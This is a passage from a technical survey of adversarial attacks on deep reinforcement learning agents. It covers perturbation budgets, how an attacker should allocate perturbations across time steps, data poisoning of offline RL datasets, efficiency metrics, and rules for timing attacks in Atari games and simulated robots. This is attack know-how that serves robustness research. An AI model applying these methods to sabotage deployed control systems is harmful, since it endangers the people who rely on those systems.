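Sun, Gao and Weng use this formula to relate the two budgets. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, B is about 3.16. Every attack that stays within ε at each step also stays within B, but an attack within B can exceed ε at some steps. If the attacker divides B equally among k steps, each perturbation has norm B/√k, and the average over the episode's T steps is B√k/T.

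| Attacked steps | Norm at each | Average perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.0032 |

All four attacks use the whole episode budget, although their average perturbations differ by a factor of about 32. A study that reports only B therefore gives an upper limit on the average perturbation, B/√T, but no lower limit. Reporting only ε has the same drawback.

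Converting between norms can widen the gap further. An L∞ budget of ε allows an L2 norm of up to ε√n in a state with n coordinates. For Pong, with n = 28,224 and ε = 1/255, that is 0.66 per step, which gives an episode budget of 20.8 over 1,000 steps. An attacker who used all of it in one step could turn 434 coordinates from black to white, which is enough to draw several fake balls. Under the original budget, no pixel could change by more than one shade. A guarantee for the episode budget would therefore cover far more attacks than the original budget allows.

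### Where to spend the budget

Suppose that a perturbation of size x_t = ‖δ_t‖ at step t lowers the return by g_t x_t, where g_t is the step's sensitivity, and that the effects of different steps add up. The total damage is then

Σ_t g_t x_t

The best way to spend depends on the budget.

| Budget | Best allocation | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| x_t ≤ ε at every step | ε at every step | ε Σ g_t |
| x_t ≤ ε, at most Γ steps | ε at the Γ most sensitive steps | ε × sum of the Γ largest g_t |
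| √(Σ x_t²) ≤ B | x_t proportional to g_t | B √(Σ g_t²) |
| (1/T) Σ x_t ≤ b | everything at the most sensitive step | bT × largest g_t |

Under a per-state cap, the attacker can't move unused budget from one step to another, so it has no reason to use less than the cap at any step. An average budget allows such transfers. Moving a unit of perturbation from a less sensitive step to a more sensitive one always increases the damage, so the attacker ends up putting the whole budget into a single step.

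The L2 case follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

Σ g_t x_t ≤ √(Σ g_t²) · √(Σ x_t²) ≤ B √(Σ g_t²)

The two sides are equal only if the sizes are proportional to the sensitivities, which gives x_t = B g_t / √(Σ g_t²). Concentrating the whole perturbation in one time step is inefficient here because the budget limits the sum of squared sizes, so doubling a perturbation uses four times as much of the budget.

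Take four steps with sensitivities g = (4, 2, 1, 1) and an L2 episode budget of 1.

| Spending | Sizes | Damage | Average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Proportional | 0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21 | 4.69 | 0.43 |
| First step only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |

Proportional spending does 17% more damage than equal spending and has a smaller average perturbation, but it isn't the best way to reduce the average. Attacking only the first step does as much damage as equal spending and halves the average perturbation. An attack that is optimal for an L2 episode budget therefore perturbs more than necessary when the goal is a small average.

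The same calculation explains the three versions of FGSM that Huang and colleagues tried, with pixels in place of steps and the gradient in place of the sensitivities. The L2 version changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, and the L1 version concentrates the change on a few pixels, as an average budget concentrates it on one step. An attacker decides separately how to distribute the perturbation within each image and across the episode, so an L1 budget for the image does not concentrate the attack in time.

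In practice, an average budget also needs a per-state cap, because pixel values have a limited range. The attacker then perturbs the most sensitive step up to the cap, then the next most sensitive, and so on until the budget runs out. With a total budget of 1 in the example and a cap of 0.5, it would perturb the first two steps by 0.5 each and cause damage of 3.

### Running out too early

This calculation assumes that the attacker knows every g_t in advance. A real attacker reaches the steps in order and has to decide whether to use the budget now or save it for a better opportunity. Two attacks with different targets illustrate the problem.

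*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an attacker who falsifies rewards during training, with a limit on each change and a total budget. A greedy version that changed the reward at every step used up the total budget early, and the agent received true rewards from then on. An adaptive version made the agent choose mostly the attacker's preferred actions even when the total budget was slightly too small for the whole attack, because the agent had learned to prefer most of those actions by the time the budget ran out.

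*ACReL* (2021) gives the attacker one budget per episode for changing the probabilities of where the agent moves in a grid with lava. In some episodes, the attacker uses the whole budget at the start and either pushes the agent into the lava or fails, leaving it to finish the task undisturbed. In others, it saves some of the budget until the agent has to pass close to the lava on its way to the goal, then uses all that remains to move the agent right next to it. These are examples, not measurements of how often each strategy succeeds, but they show that an episode budget is harder to use well than a per-state one because the best perturbation depends on the remaining budget as well as the current state.

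### Thresholds

The linear model also fails for victims with a few discrete actions, such as a DQN agent playing Pong. A small perturbation usually has no effect on such a victim, and a slightly larger one may change the action completely. If m_t is the decision margin at step t and c_t the cost of the wrong action, the damage is

c_t if x_t ≥ m_t, and 0 otherwise

Anything below the margin is wasted, and so is anything above it.

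Suppose changing the actions at the four steps does damage of 4, 2, 1 and 1, each step has a margin of 0.5, and the L2 budget is still 1. Equal perturbations change all four actions, for a total damage of 8. Perturbations proportional to these damages reach the margin only at the first step and do damage of 4, so the strategy that was better in the linear model is now worse. If the margins are 0.6 instead, equal perturbations change no actions. The best attack then perturbs each of the first two steps by 0.6, for a total damage of 6 and an average perturbation of 0.3 over the four steps.

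Choosing which steps to attack is now a knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value and the total weight must stay within a limit. Under an average budget, the weight of a step is its margin m_t and the value is the damage c_t, so the ratio c_t / m_t is a useful guide. A step with a damage of 2 and a margin of 0.2 gives 10 units of damage per unit of perturbation. A step with a damage of 4 and a margin of 1 gives only 4, although it does twice as much damage in total. An attacker who chooses steps by damage alone can therefore use more perturbation than necessary.

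The linear model can also fail when actions are continuous. If a robot already chooses nearly the best force for each joint, a tiny error barely reduces the return, because the return is flat near its maximum. The damage then grows roughly with the square of the perturbation, and concentrating the attack on one step is best even under an L2 episode budget. Both exceptions, like the linear model, rely on the assumption that the damage from each step is independent of the other steps. This is rarely true, because one mistake changes the states that follow.

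### The same rule for poisoned data

The proportional rule has a use in attacks on training data. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and never tries anything out during training. Qiu and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an attacker should distribute changes over such a dataset. They measure the importance of record i by its temporal-difference (TD) error:

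TD_i = r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the gap between the network's estimate for an action and the estimate it could make after observing the reward and the next state. A record with a large error has a strong influence on what the network learns. Qiu and Li then maximize

Σ_i |TD_i| x_i subject to Σ_i x_i² ≤ C

which is the L2 problem above with |TD_i| as the sensitivity and C as the square of the budget. The solution makes each change proportional to |TD_i|.

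They tested it on Walker2d with four learning algorithms and seven budget settings for each. An agent trained with one of the algorithms, CQL, earned 3,718 on clean data. In one setting, the four attacks they compared lowered this by increasing amounts:

| Attack | Return after training | Further reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on random records | 3,152 | 566 |
| Gradient-based changes to random records | 2,129 | 1,023 |
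| Equal changes to records with large TD errors | 929 | 1,200 |
| Changes proportional to TD error | 681 | 248 |

The proportional attack did the most damage in 27 of the 28 comparisons. In the exception, also with CQL, the return was 924 under the proportional attack and 859 under the attack with equal changes. The advantage is fairly small. In the setting shown, dividing the budget proportionally accounts for only 8% of the total damage, while using the gradient and choosing the right records account for 73%.

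Qiu and Li's derivation also uses only the TD error to estimate a record's influence. That influence also depends on the curvature of the loss and the gradient of the record's Q-value, but they leave out the curvature because it takes too much computation and the gradient because they expect it to vary smoothly. The rule is optimal for the simplified objective but only approximately optimal for the return. The results do not carry over directly to a trained victim, whose Q-network no longer changes.

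### Budgets that follow the meaning of a state

A fixed ε treats all states alike, although the same change can be harmless in one and decisive in another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, propose a budget that takes this into account. Let Q* be the Q-function of the best possible policy. The intrinsic neighbourhood of a state contains only those permitted observations for which the best action is the same:

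B*(s) = { s′ ∈ B(s) : argmax_a Q*(s′, a) = argmax_a Q*(s, a) }

If the ball in Pong is well below the paddle, the intrinsic neighbourhood includes observations that show the ball slightly higher, because moving down is still right, but not observations that show it above the paddle.

Under this restriction, an attack cannot harm a perfect player, because the best action for the false state is also the best action for the true one. Any damage done within intrinsic neighbourhoods is therefore due to errors in the victim's network. Outside them, even a perfect player can go wrong, because the best actions for the two states may differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under the restriction, the best policy without an attack is also the best policy against the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues had shown earlier that, for general sets B(s), there may be no single policy that is best in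 every state.

The idea's practical value depends on how often B*(s) differs from the ordinary ball of radius ε. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that the two can differ only near states where two actions tie for best, or near points where Q* jumps and the best action changes. Suppose a game's state is the ball's height relative to the paddle, between −1 and 1, and the best action switches at 0. With ε = 0.01, the two sets differ only for heights within 0.01 of zero, which is 1% of the range. The researchers conclude that such states are rare in complex tasks, and estimate their volume at about ε^d for a state with d dimensions.

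That estimate looks too optimistic. If Q* is continuous, the regions where different actions are best must meet along a boundary, which is generally a surface rather than a few isolated points. The volume within ε of a surface shrinks in proportion to ε, much more slowly than ε^d. Volume is also a poor guide to how often an agent visits these states. A good CartPole agent keeps the pole nearly upright most of the time, and the best push switches between left and right near that position, so the exceptional states may make up a large part of the episode even if they occupy little of the state space.

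Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with a method based on their theory. On four Atari games, the agents' scores during training were almost the same with and without a ten-step PGD attack. This is good evidence that robustness need not reduce performance in those games. But it does not test the intrinsic neighbourhood as a budget, because nobody can compute B*(s) without knowing Q*.

### Keeping part of the return within reach

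To train robust agents, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the size of the perturbation according to its effect on the task. They argue that a fixed ε makes attacks too weak in some states and too strong in others. For example, an agent can recover from a badly distorted observation on open ground, but the same distortion may make the task impossible on a narrow bridge that it must cross. The agent can't learn if it always fails.

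They therefore require that a share α of the return at stake stays achievable. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving for a state and action if

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

Each Q is the best return an agent can achieve under attack ξ, under the worst permitted attack, or with no attack. If the best return is 10 with no attack and 2 under the worst permitted attack, and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve at least 6.8 under ξ. If α is 1, the attack must not lower the achievable return, and if α is 0, the ordinary budget is the only limit.

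A perturbation to an observation is split into a unit-length direction and a magnitude η. An existing attack supplies the direction. The magnitude is chosen as follows.

1. A neural network learns to predict the return for each state and magnitude, assuming that later perturbations are also reward-preserving.
2. At each step, the method tries 40 magnitudes, starting with the maximum and reducing it by a quarter each time.
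3. It selects the largest magnitude η* for which the predicted return satisfies the condition.
4. For training, it draws the actual magnitude at random, with a 99% chance of a value below η*.

Because the magnitude is drawn from an exponential distribution, its mean is only about 22% of η*. The best possible agent is unknown in practice, so a slowly updated copy of the agent in training is used instead.

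Schott, Gherbi and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with L2 perturbations. They first attacked a fixed agent with a maximum magnitude of 0.3. A smaller α led to a larger average magnitude and a lower return, and the return went back to normal as α approached 1. This experiment links the average perturbation directly to the damage, which few studies do. It doesn't show that the method achieves a given amount of damage with the smallest possible average. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the method reduces perturbations where mistakes do a lot of damage and allows large ones where they do little, while an attacker trying to keep the average low would do the opposite.

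In the main experiment, the agent trained for another 30 million steps under attack and was then tested at several fixed magnitudes. Agents trained at one constant magnitude did well at that magnitude and poorly at others. Agents trained with magnitudes drawn uniformly at random coped with a wider range. The reward-preserving method did better still, with the best results at α = 0.6, and it also preserved more of the return without an attack. In tests with other attacks, agents trained for a particular magnitude sometimes did slightly better at that magnitude than those trained with the reward-preserving method.

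These results support varying the size of perturbations during training, but the evidence comes from one task, one learning algorithm and three training runs per setting. The reward-preserving method also had three parameters to tune, while the simpler methods had one, so part of its advantage may come from the larger parameter search.

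## How is the efficiency of an attack measured?

Researchers use "efficient" to mean at least four things. An efficient attack may add small perturbations, perturb few steps, compute each perturbation quickly, or need little training and few queries. A query is one observation that the attacker feeds to the victim to learn its response. An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

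### Size and number of perturbations

The average perturbation is the attack ratio multiplied by the mean norm at the attacked steps. Perturbing 4% of the steps by 0.01 therefore gives an average of 0.0004, while perturbing every step by 0.001 gives 0.001. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the two attacks compare as follows.

| | 0.01 on 4% of steps | 0.001 on every step |
|---|---|---|
| Average perturbation | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
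| Largest perturbation | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| L2 norm of the whole sequence | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Perturbations to compute | 40 | 1,000 |

The sparse attack has a lower average perturbation and needs far less computation, but its peak perturbation is ten times higher and it uses twice as much of an L2 episode budget, so either attack could be considered more efficient depending on the measure.

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) counted attacked pixels and attacked frames separately. In the Atari game Breakout, changing a single pixel, about 0.01% of the input, significantly lowered the scores of all the agents they tested. Against the DQN agent, attacking about 1% of the frames was enough. These counts don't determine the average perturbation in L2 or L∞, because they leave out how much each pixel changed.

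The average perturbation also depends on how long the episode lasts. If an attacker perturbs each of the first 10 steps of CartPole by 0.01 and the pole falls at step 10, the average is 0.01. If the pole had stayed up for all 500 steps, the same perturbations would have averaged only 0.0002, so the successful attack looks fifty times less efficient than the failed one. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* addresses a similar problem in measuring damage. An attack that ends an episode early can lower the total number of safety violations while making them more frequent, so the study also reports violations per step and how often episodes end early. For perturbations, reporting the sum and the episode length alongside the average would solve the problem.

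### Computing time

Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues (2022), in *ACADIA*, set out to compute strong perturbations quickly. Their three attacks start from a random point near the true state and take 20 gradient steps, much like PGD. One of them, miACADIA, adds momentum, which means that each step follows a running total of the gradients instead of the latest one alone:

g_k = μ g_{k−1} + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

Here μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. They use three measures:

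- execution time = total computing time / number of perturbed states
- success rate = successful perturbations / attempted perturbations
- average reward = sum of the episode returns / number of episodes

In a game, an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the victim's action, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim takes the action the attacker chose. Ali and colleagues perturbed every step, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for every attack except the Carlini–Wagner method (CW), which searches for a small L2 perturbation. The table shows their untargeted attacks on Pong. The defended agent had trained with RADIAL, which penalizes sensitivity to perturbations.

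| Attack | Time per perturbation | Actions changed, undefended | Return, undefended | Return, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 6 ms | 85% | −21 | +20.7 |
| CW, 20 steps | 21 ms | 100% | −21 | +20.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 94 ms | 100% | −21 | −20.9 |
| miACADIA, 20 steps | 126 ms | 100% | −21 | −20.9 |
| CW, 1,000 steps | 716 ms | 100% | −21 | +20.9 |

Ali and colleagues describe ACADIA as nine times faster than CW, based on a comparison with 1,000 steps of CW. Against the undefended agent, 20 steps of CW did the same damage in a sixth of miACADIA's time, and FGSM was faster still. However, CW needed the extra steps for targeted attacks on Pong, where its success rate was 16% with 20 steps and 100% with 1,000.

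ACADIA's advantage over CW is clearest against the defended agent, although PGD matched ACADIA there in less time. The results don't include perturbation sizes, so they don't show whether CW failed because its search was worse or because its perturbations were smaller.

Computing times also depend on the machine. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM in Pong on a computer with a graphics processor, compared with Ali and colleagues' 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They calculated that an attacker has about 16 milliseconds before the next frame arrives. One of their own attacks takes about 36 seconds to compute a single perturbation in advance, then 0.027 milliseconds to add it to each frame. With a budget of 0.01, it lowered the DQN agent's score to −21, as FGSM did.

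### Queries and training

Black-box attackers face a similar choice between preparing in advance and working during the attack. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) count environment steps during training, victim queries during training, and victim queries at each attacked step. They attacked simulated robots that take images as input, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. SimBA, an existing attack that needs no training, made 400 queries per step and cut the return on a running task from 859 to 52. SEBA cut the return to 1.6 with no queries during the attack, but its training took 800,000 victim queries and 160,000 environment steps.

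At 400 queries per step, SimBA uses 800,000 queries over 2,000 attacked steps. An attacker who perturbs every step of a 1,000-step episode attacks that many steps in two episodes, while one who perturbs 4% of the steps needs 50 episodes. Sparse attacks therefore make training in advance less worthwhile.

An attacker can also use other information in place of queries. The demonstration-guided attack doesn't query the victim beyond the victim's normal operation, but it needs 20 recorded episodes and 12,000 practice steps in a matching environment. The amount of data needed for training matters to defenders too. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, generally prefer defences that don't train against a learned attacker, because such an attacker has to collect additional episodes.

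### PGN and its measure of stealth

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PGN*, trained a perturbation generation network that produces a perturbation in a single pass. The fastest version took around 0.0001 seconds, compared with around 0.1 seconds for CW. They also proposed a measure of stealth, the action consistency ratio:

ACR = N_same / N_total

N_same is the number of steps at which the victim chooses the same action with and without the perturbation. The idea is that a bystander will become suspicious if a Pong paddle keeps moving away from the ball. Unlike the KL divergence, the ratio requires knowing what the victim would have done at each step without the attack.

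In Space Invaders, one version of PGN lowered the score from 719 to 285 with an ACR of 33%. PGD lowered it further, to 179, but changed every action. The ratio also shows how much of the attack was wasted. An attacker who could predict which perturbations would leave the action unchanged could skip a third of PGN's perturbations in Space Invaders and do the same damage.

Li, Li and colleagues then combined damage and stealth in one index:

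AR = 0.5 ΔR + 0.49 ACR + 0.01 PSNR

ΔR is the share of the possible damage that the attack achieves. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures image quality in decibels and rises as the perturbed image gets closer to the original. Two versions of PGN scored between 0.53 and 0.70 over four games, and the better of the two beat FGSM, PGD and CW in every game.

However, the index has a serious flaw, because it can rate an attack highly when it does little or nothing. An attacker who does nothing has a ΔR of 0, an ACR of 1 and, on the researchers' scale, a PSNR of 100, which gives an index of 1.49. The researchers avoid this by excluding attacks that leave more than half of the actions unchanged and remove less than half of the return. One excluded attack, which lowered the Ms. Pac-Man score only from 2,155 to 2,144, would have had an index of 0.65, higher than the 0.61 of the best attack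 they ranked in that game.

### Fixing the damage or fixing the budget

For a fairer comparison, researchers can fix a target return and compare the average perturbation each attack needs to reach it, or fix the perturbation budget and compare the returns. Fixing the return directly shows how small an attack can be, but it requires testing each attack at many budgets. Most studies fix the budget, which takes less work.

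The distribution-aware attack DAPGD is an example of a fixed-budget comparison. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, designed it for victims that choose actions at random from a continuous range. Ordinary PGD samples one action and pushes the policy away from it, but the victim can often choose a nearby action that is just as good. DAPGD instead increases the Bhattacharyya distance between the policy's action distributions for the true and perturbed states:

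D = −ln ∫ √( π(a | s) π(a | s + δ) ) da

The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD and seven other attacks on a simulated racing car, all with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The table compares DAPGD with the best of the others in each test. The defended agents had additional training against PGD.

| Task | Starting return | Best other attack | DAPGD | Extra drop in return |
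|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 6.5% |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 4.8% |
| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 44.7% |
| Goal, defended | 24.7 | 22.4 | 21.2 | 49.1% |
| Circle, defended | 39.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 | 5.6% |
| Button, defended | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 21.4% |

Duan and colleagues report a 22.03% larger reward drop, which is the average of the last column. Three of the six values in that column are below 7%, and the largest comes from a defended agent that lost little return under any attack.

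DAPGD did 22% more damage on average with the same budget as the other attack, but this doesn't mean it could do the same damage with a 22% smaller perturbation. The possible saving depends on how damage grows with ε. If damage is proportional to ε, DAPGD could match the other attack with a budget 18% smaller, since 1/1.22 is 0.82. If damage grows with the square of ε, the saving is only 9.5%, and if it grows with the square root, 33%. Duan and colleagues tested only one budget and did not report the size of the perturbations. Their printed algorithm adds the clipped perturbation to the already perturbed state instead of the true one, which would exceed the budget. This is probably a misprint, but measured sizes would have shown whether it was.

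Comparing attacks at a single budget can also hide differences between them. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, every attack in the table reduced the undefended Pong agent to −21, the lowest possible score, so the returns could not show which attack was strongest. Tekgul and Marchal found that a defended Pong agent scored 21 under all five of their attacks at a budget of 0.01, but between −14.6 and −21 at 0.02.

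Testing several budgets solves both problems. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks on image classifiers by plotting accuracy against perturbation size and measuring the area under each curve. It gave every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the network. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) offers a similar test for reinforcement learning, plotting return against ε. Plotting return against the average perturbation instead would show how much damage an attack does at a given average and what average it needs to do a given amount of damage.

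### Conditions for a fair comparison

Even at several budgets, a comparison of attacks is fair only if they target the same trained network, use the same norm and input scaling, handle stacked frames the same way, have the same access to the victim, and run for enough episodes. The network matters because the victim's score in Pong under FGSM rose from −21 to +20.7 when Ali and colleagues switched to a defended agent.

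The same numerical limit can allow perturbations of very different sizes depending on the norm. Li, Li and colleagues used 0.1 as FGSM's limit for each pixel, but as an L2 threshold for PGN. On an input the size of Pong's, an FGSM perturbation of 0.1 per pixel has an L2 norm of 16.8, which is 168 times PGN's threshold. Mohan and colleagues use L∞ for agents with discrete actions and L2 for agents with continuous actions. In their driving task, which has 25 input numbers, an L∞ limit of 0.05 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.25, five times as much as an L2 limit of 0.05 allows.

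Input scaling can be equally misleading. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each by 0.1 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels. Li, Li and colleagues report about 6 decibels for FGSM in Pong, which would correspond to a typical change of 0.5. They must therefore have measured the perturbation and the image quality on different scales.

Stacked frames affect both how many steps count as attacked and what access an attack needs. If the victim receives one new image per decision and keeps the last four, a perturbed image influences four decisions. An attacker who perturbs one image in 100 can therefore alter four inputs in 100. Researchers usually apply FGSM to all four images at once. Tekgul and Marchal point out that this requires rewriting images already in the victim's memory, so their own attacks perturb only incoming images.

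Access to the victim's gradients is also a large advantage. In Huang, Jin and colleagues' tests on Pong, a white-box attack called PA-AD lowered the score from 21 to −21, while SEBA, which works without those gradients, lowered it to 3.

The number of episodes determines how small a difference the test can detect. Li, Li and colleagues averaged over 10 episodes, and Duan and colleagues over 1,000. If returns have a standard deviation of 5 across episodes, the standard error of the average is 1.6 with 10 episodes and 0.16 with 1,000. With 10 episodes per attack, a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

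## Do simple rules find the moments worth attacking?

In Pong, a wrong move does the victim little harm while the ball is far away but can lose it the point when the ball is close. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* illustrates this with two steps from one rally. Perturbing the observation at step 25 has no effect on the reward, while a small perturbation at step 84 changes the victim's action from up to down, and the victim then misses the ball. An attacker who could recognize moments like step 84 as they arrive could leave most other steps unperturbed.

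The most reliable way to find the moments worth attacking would be to play on from each step with and without the perturbation and compare the results, but nobody can do this during a live game. Researchers have instead looked for a number that the attacker can get from the victim's network in a single pass. The simplest rules use the victim's estimates of how good its actions or its current state are.

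### The gap between the best and worst actions

Lin and colleagues call their rule the strategically-timed attack. If the victim's network gives a probability for each action, as an A3C agent's does, the attacker computes the gap between the largest and the smallest:

c(s_t) = max_a π(a | s_t) − min_a π(a | s_t)

The attacker perturbs the observation if c(s_t) is at least a threshold β. The reasoning is that a well-trained agent gives all actions similar probabilities when the choice hardly matters, and strongly prefers one action when a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

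For a DQN agent, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(Q(s_t, a) / T) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q(s_t, a′) / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action, and Lin and colleagues set it to 1. The table shows the results for the earlier Pong example, assuming a Q-value of −0.6 for staying, and for a state in which the ball has just left the paddle.

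| State | | Down | Stay | Up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball close | Q-value | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 | |
| | Probability | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Ball leaving | Q-value | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | |
| | Probability | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.007 |

With β = 0.3, the attacker perturbs the first state and ignores the second.

The gap also depends on details unrelated to the danger. If both of Pong's duplicate actions for each effect are counted, all the probabilities halve and the gap in the first state drops to 0.27, just below the threshold, although the ball is as close as before. Raising T to 10 shrinks the gap to 0.05, and lowering T to 0.1 brings the gap close to 1. A threshold that works for one victim may therefore be useless for another. The threshold also doesn't fix the number of attacked steps, which depends on the states the victim reaches once it starts making mistakes.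 An attacker who may perturb at most Γ steps therefore has to find a suitable β by trial and error.

At each selected step, Lin and colleagues searched for a perturbation that would make the victim choose its least-preferred action. They used the Carlini–Wagner method with the L∞ norm and stopped the search once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007, a little under two intensity levels in an 8-bit image.

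They tested the rule on agents trained with A3C and DQN in five Atari games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They varied β to change the fraction of steps attacked and measured the victim's score at each fraction. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as far as attacking all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

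This is good evidence that about three quarters of the perturbations were unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the gap picks out the right quarter, because Lin and colleagues didn't compare their rule with attacking the same number of randomly chosen steps. If perturbing every step is far more than enough to ruin a game, a random quarter might also be enough. They also tried a range of thresholds, and 25% is the lowest ratio that matched the full attack. A real attacker wouldn't know the best threshold in advance.

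### Waiting until the victim expects to score

Kos and Song compared their rule with another way of choosing the same number of steps. An A3C agent learns an estimate of the value V(s) alongside its policy. They wanted to disrupt the agent when it was close to a reward, so in their attack on Pong they perturbed a frame only if the estimate for the true frame was above 1.4. A point is worth 1, so an estimate of 1.4 predicts more reward than the next point alone would give.

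The value rule selected about 120 frames per game, and each received an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001. A comparison attack applied the same kind of perturbation to every tenth frame, about 125 per game. The value rule was very effective, while attacking every tenth frame did not work well. Since the number and size of the perturbations were nearly the same, the difference must come from the timing. However, the evidence covers only one game, one type of agent and one threshold.

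The value rule works only if the victim's value estimates are highest when its choice of action still matters, which the gap rule doesn't assume. Adding 1 to every Q-value in a state raises the value by 1 but leaves the gap unchanged. In Pong, the value is high when the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, because the victim is about to score, but no action can affect the point any more. The value may be low when the victim is badly placed and only one action will save the point, even though the choice matters a great deal. Pong seems to meet the value rule's condition often enough, but it's possible to construct environments in which both rules select the wrong steps.

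Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation on every tenth frame and adding it unchanged to the frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. It saves nine tenths of the computation but does not reduce the average perturbation, which stays at 0.001 because the attacker still perturbs every frame. Perturbing only every tenth frame had failed, so the attack needed to perturb the frames in between, but it could reuse an earlier perturbation to do so.

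*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan et al., 2019) also uses the similarity between neighbouring frames. Its "online sequential attacks" compute a perturbation from a few frames and apply it to later ones, which helps slow attacks most. For example, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each input coordinate and querying the victim each time. This takes two queries per coordinate, or 56,448 for one Pong state. The paper classifies this attack as too slow to repeat for every frame in real time, but fast enough if the attacker reuses the result.

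### Skipping steps at regular intervals

The benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026) shows in more detail how much less damage an attack does when it skips steps without a rule for choosing them. It covers four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment and carry an internal state from one frame to the next. The table gives results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four, on four simulated control tasks. The white-box attack tries to lower the agent's estimate of its future return. Each score is a share of the maximum return, averaged over L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.12.

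| Frames perturbed | Attack ratio | Score under attack | Score under random noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.442 | 0.912 | 0.470 |
| First half of the episode | 1/2 | 0.678 | 0.935 | 0.257 |
| Second half of the episode | 1/2 | 0.737 | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| Every second | 1/2 | 0.678 | 0.922 | 0.244 |
| Every fourth | 1/4 | 0.890 | 0.954 | 0.064 |
| Every sixth | 1/6 | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.022 |

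Perturbing every second frame halves the average perturbation and keeps about half of the extra damage that the full attack does compared with random noise. Perturbing every fourth frame keeps only 14% of this extra damage, and every sixth frame 5%. Perturbing every frame of one episode in four would keep 25% with the same average perturbation as perturbing every fourth frame, so regular spacing can be worse than skipping whole episodes.

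These figures make it more likely that the choice of steps mattered in Lin and colleagues' Atari experiments. They don't prove that attacking a random quarter of the steps would have failed there, because the agents here differ a lot from the Atari players.

### Do the victim's estimates reveal the cost of a mistake?

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) compared the gap with the measured harm from mistakes. They saved the game at some step and let the victim play on normally. Then they repeatedly returned to the saved step, forced the victim to take n random actions in a row, and let it continue. They measured the harm as the average drop in the discounted return. They tested an A3C agent and an APE-X agent (a variant of DQN) in both Pong and the shooting game Beamrider, with n between 1 and 32.

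Their version of the gap is the difference between the largest and smallest log-probabilities for A3C, and between the largest and smallest Q-values for APE-X. This improves on the original. In the Pong example with the ball close, the difference in Q-values is 1.6 however many duplicate actions there are. If the Q-values are correct, it also equals the expected loss from switching to the worst action once.

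Even so, Grushin and colleagues found a "noisy, weak relationship" between the gap and the measured loss of reward. In Beamrider, as many as four random actions barely reduced the A3C agent's reward in many of the states with the largest gaps. In Pong, the A3C agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of some states with moderate gaps. They also point out that the action the victim ranks lowest may not be bad. A trained agent rarely takes that action, so it has had little need to learn exactly how bad it is. This is a particular problem for Lin and colleagues' attack, which uses the lowest-ranked action both to choose the step and as the target of the perturbation.

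The gap is still large just before a loss far more often than chance would predict. When the A3C agent lost in Beamrider, the gap just before the loss was among the highest 5% in 47% of cases, compared with 22% for the APE-X agent. For a measure unrelated to danger, the figure would be about 5%. The agents weren't under attack when they lost, so these results don't show that an attacker could have caused the losses.

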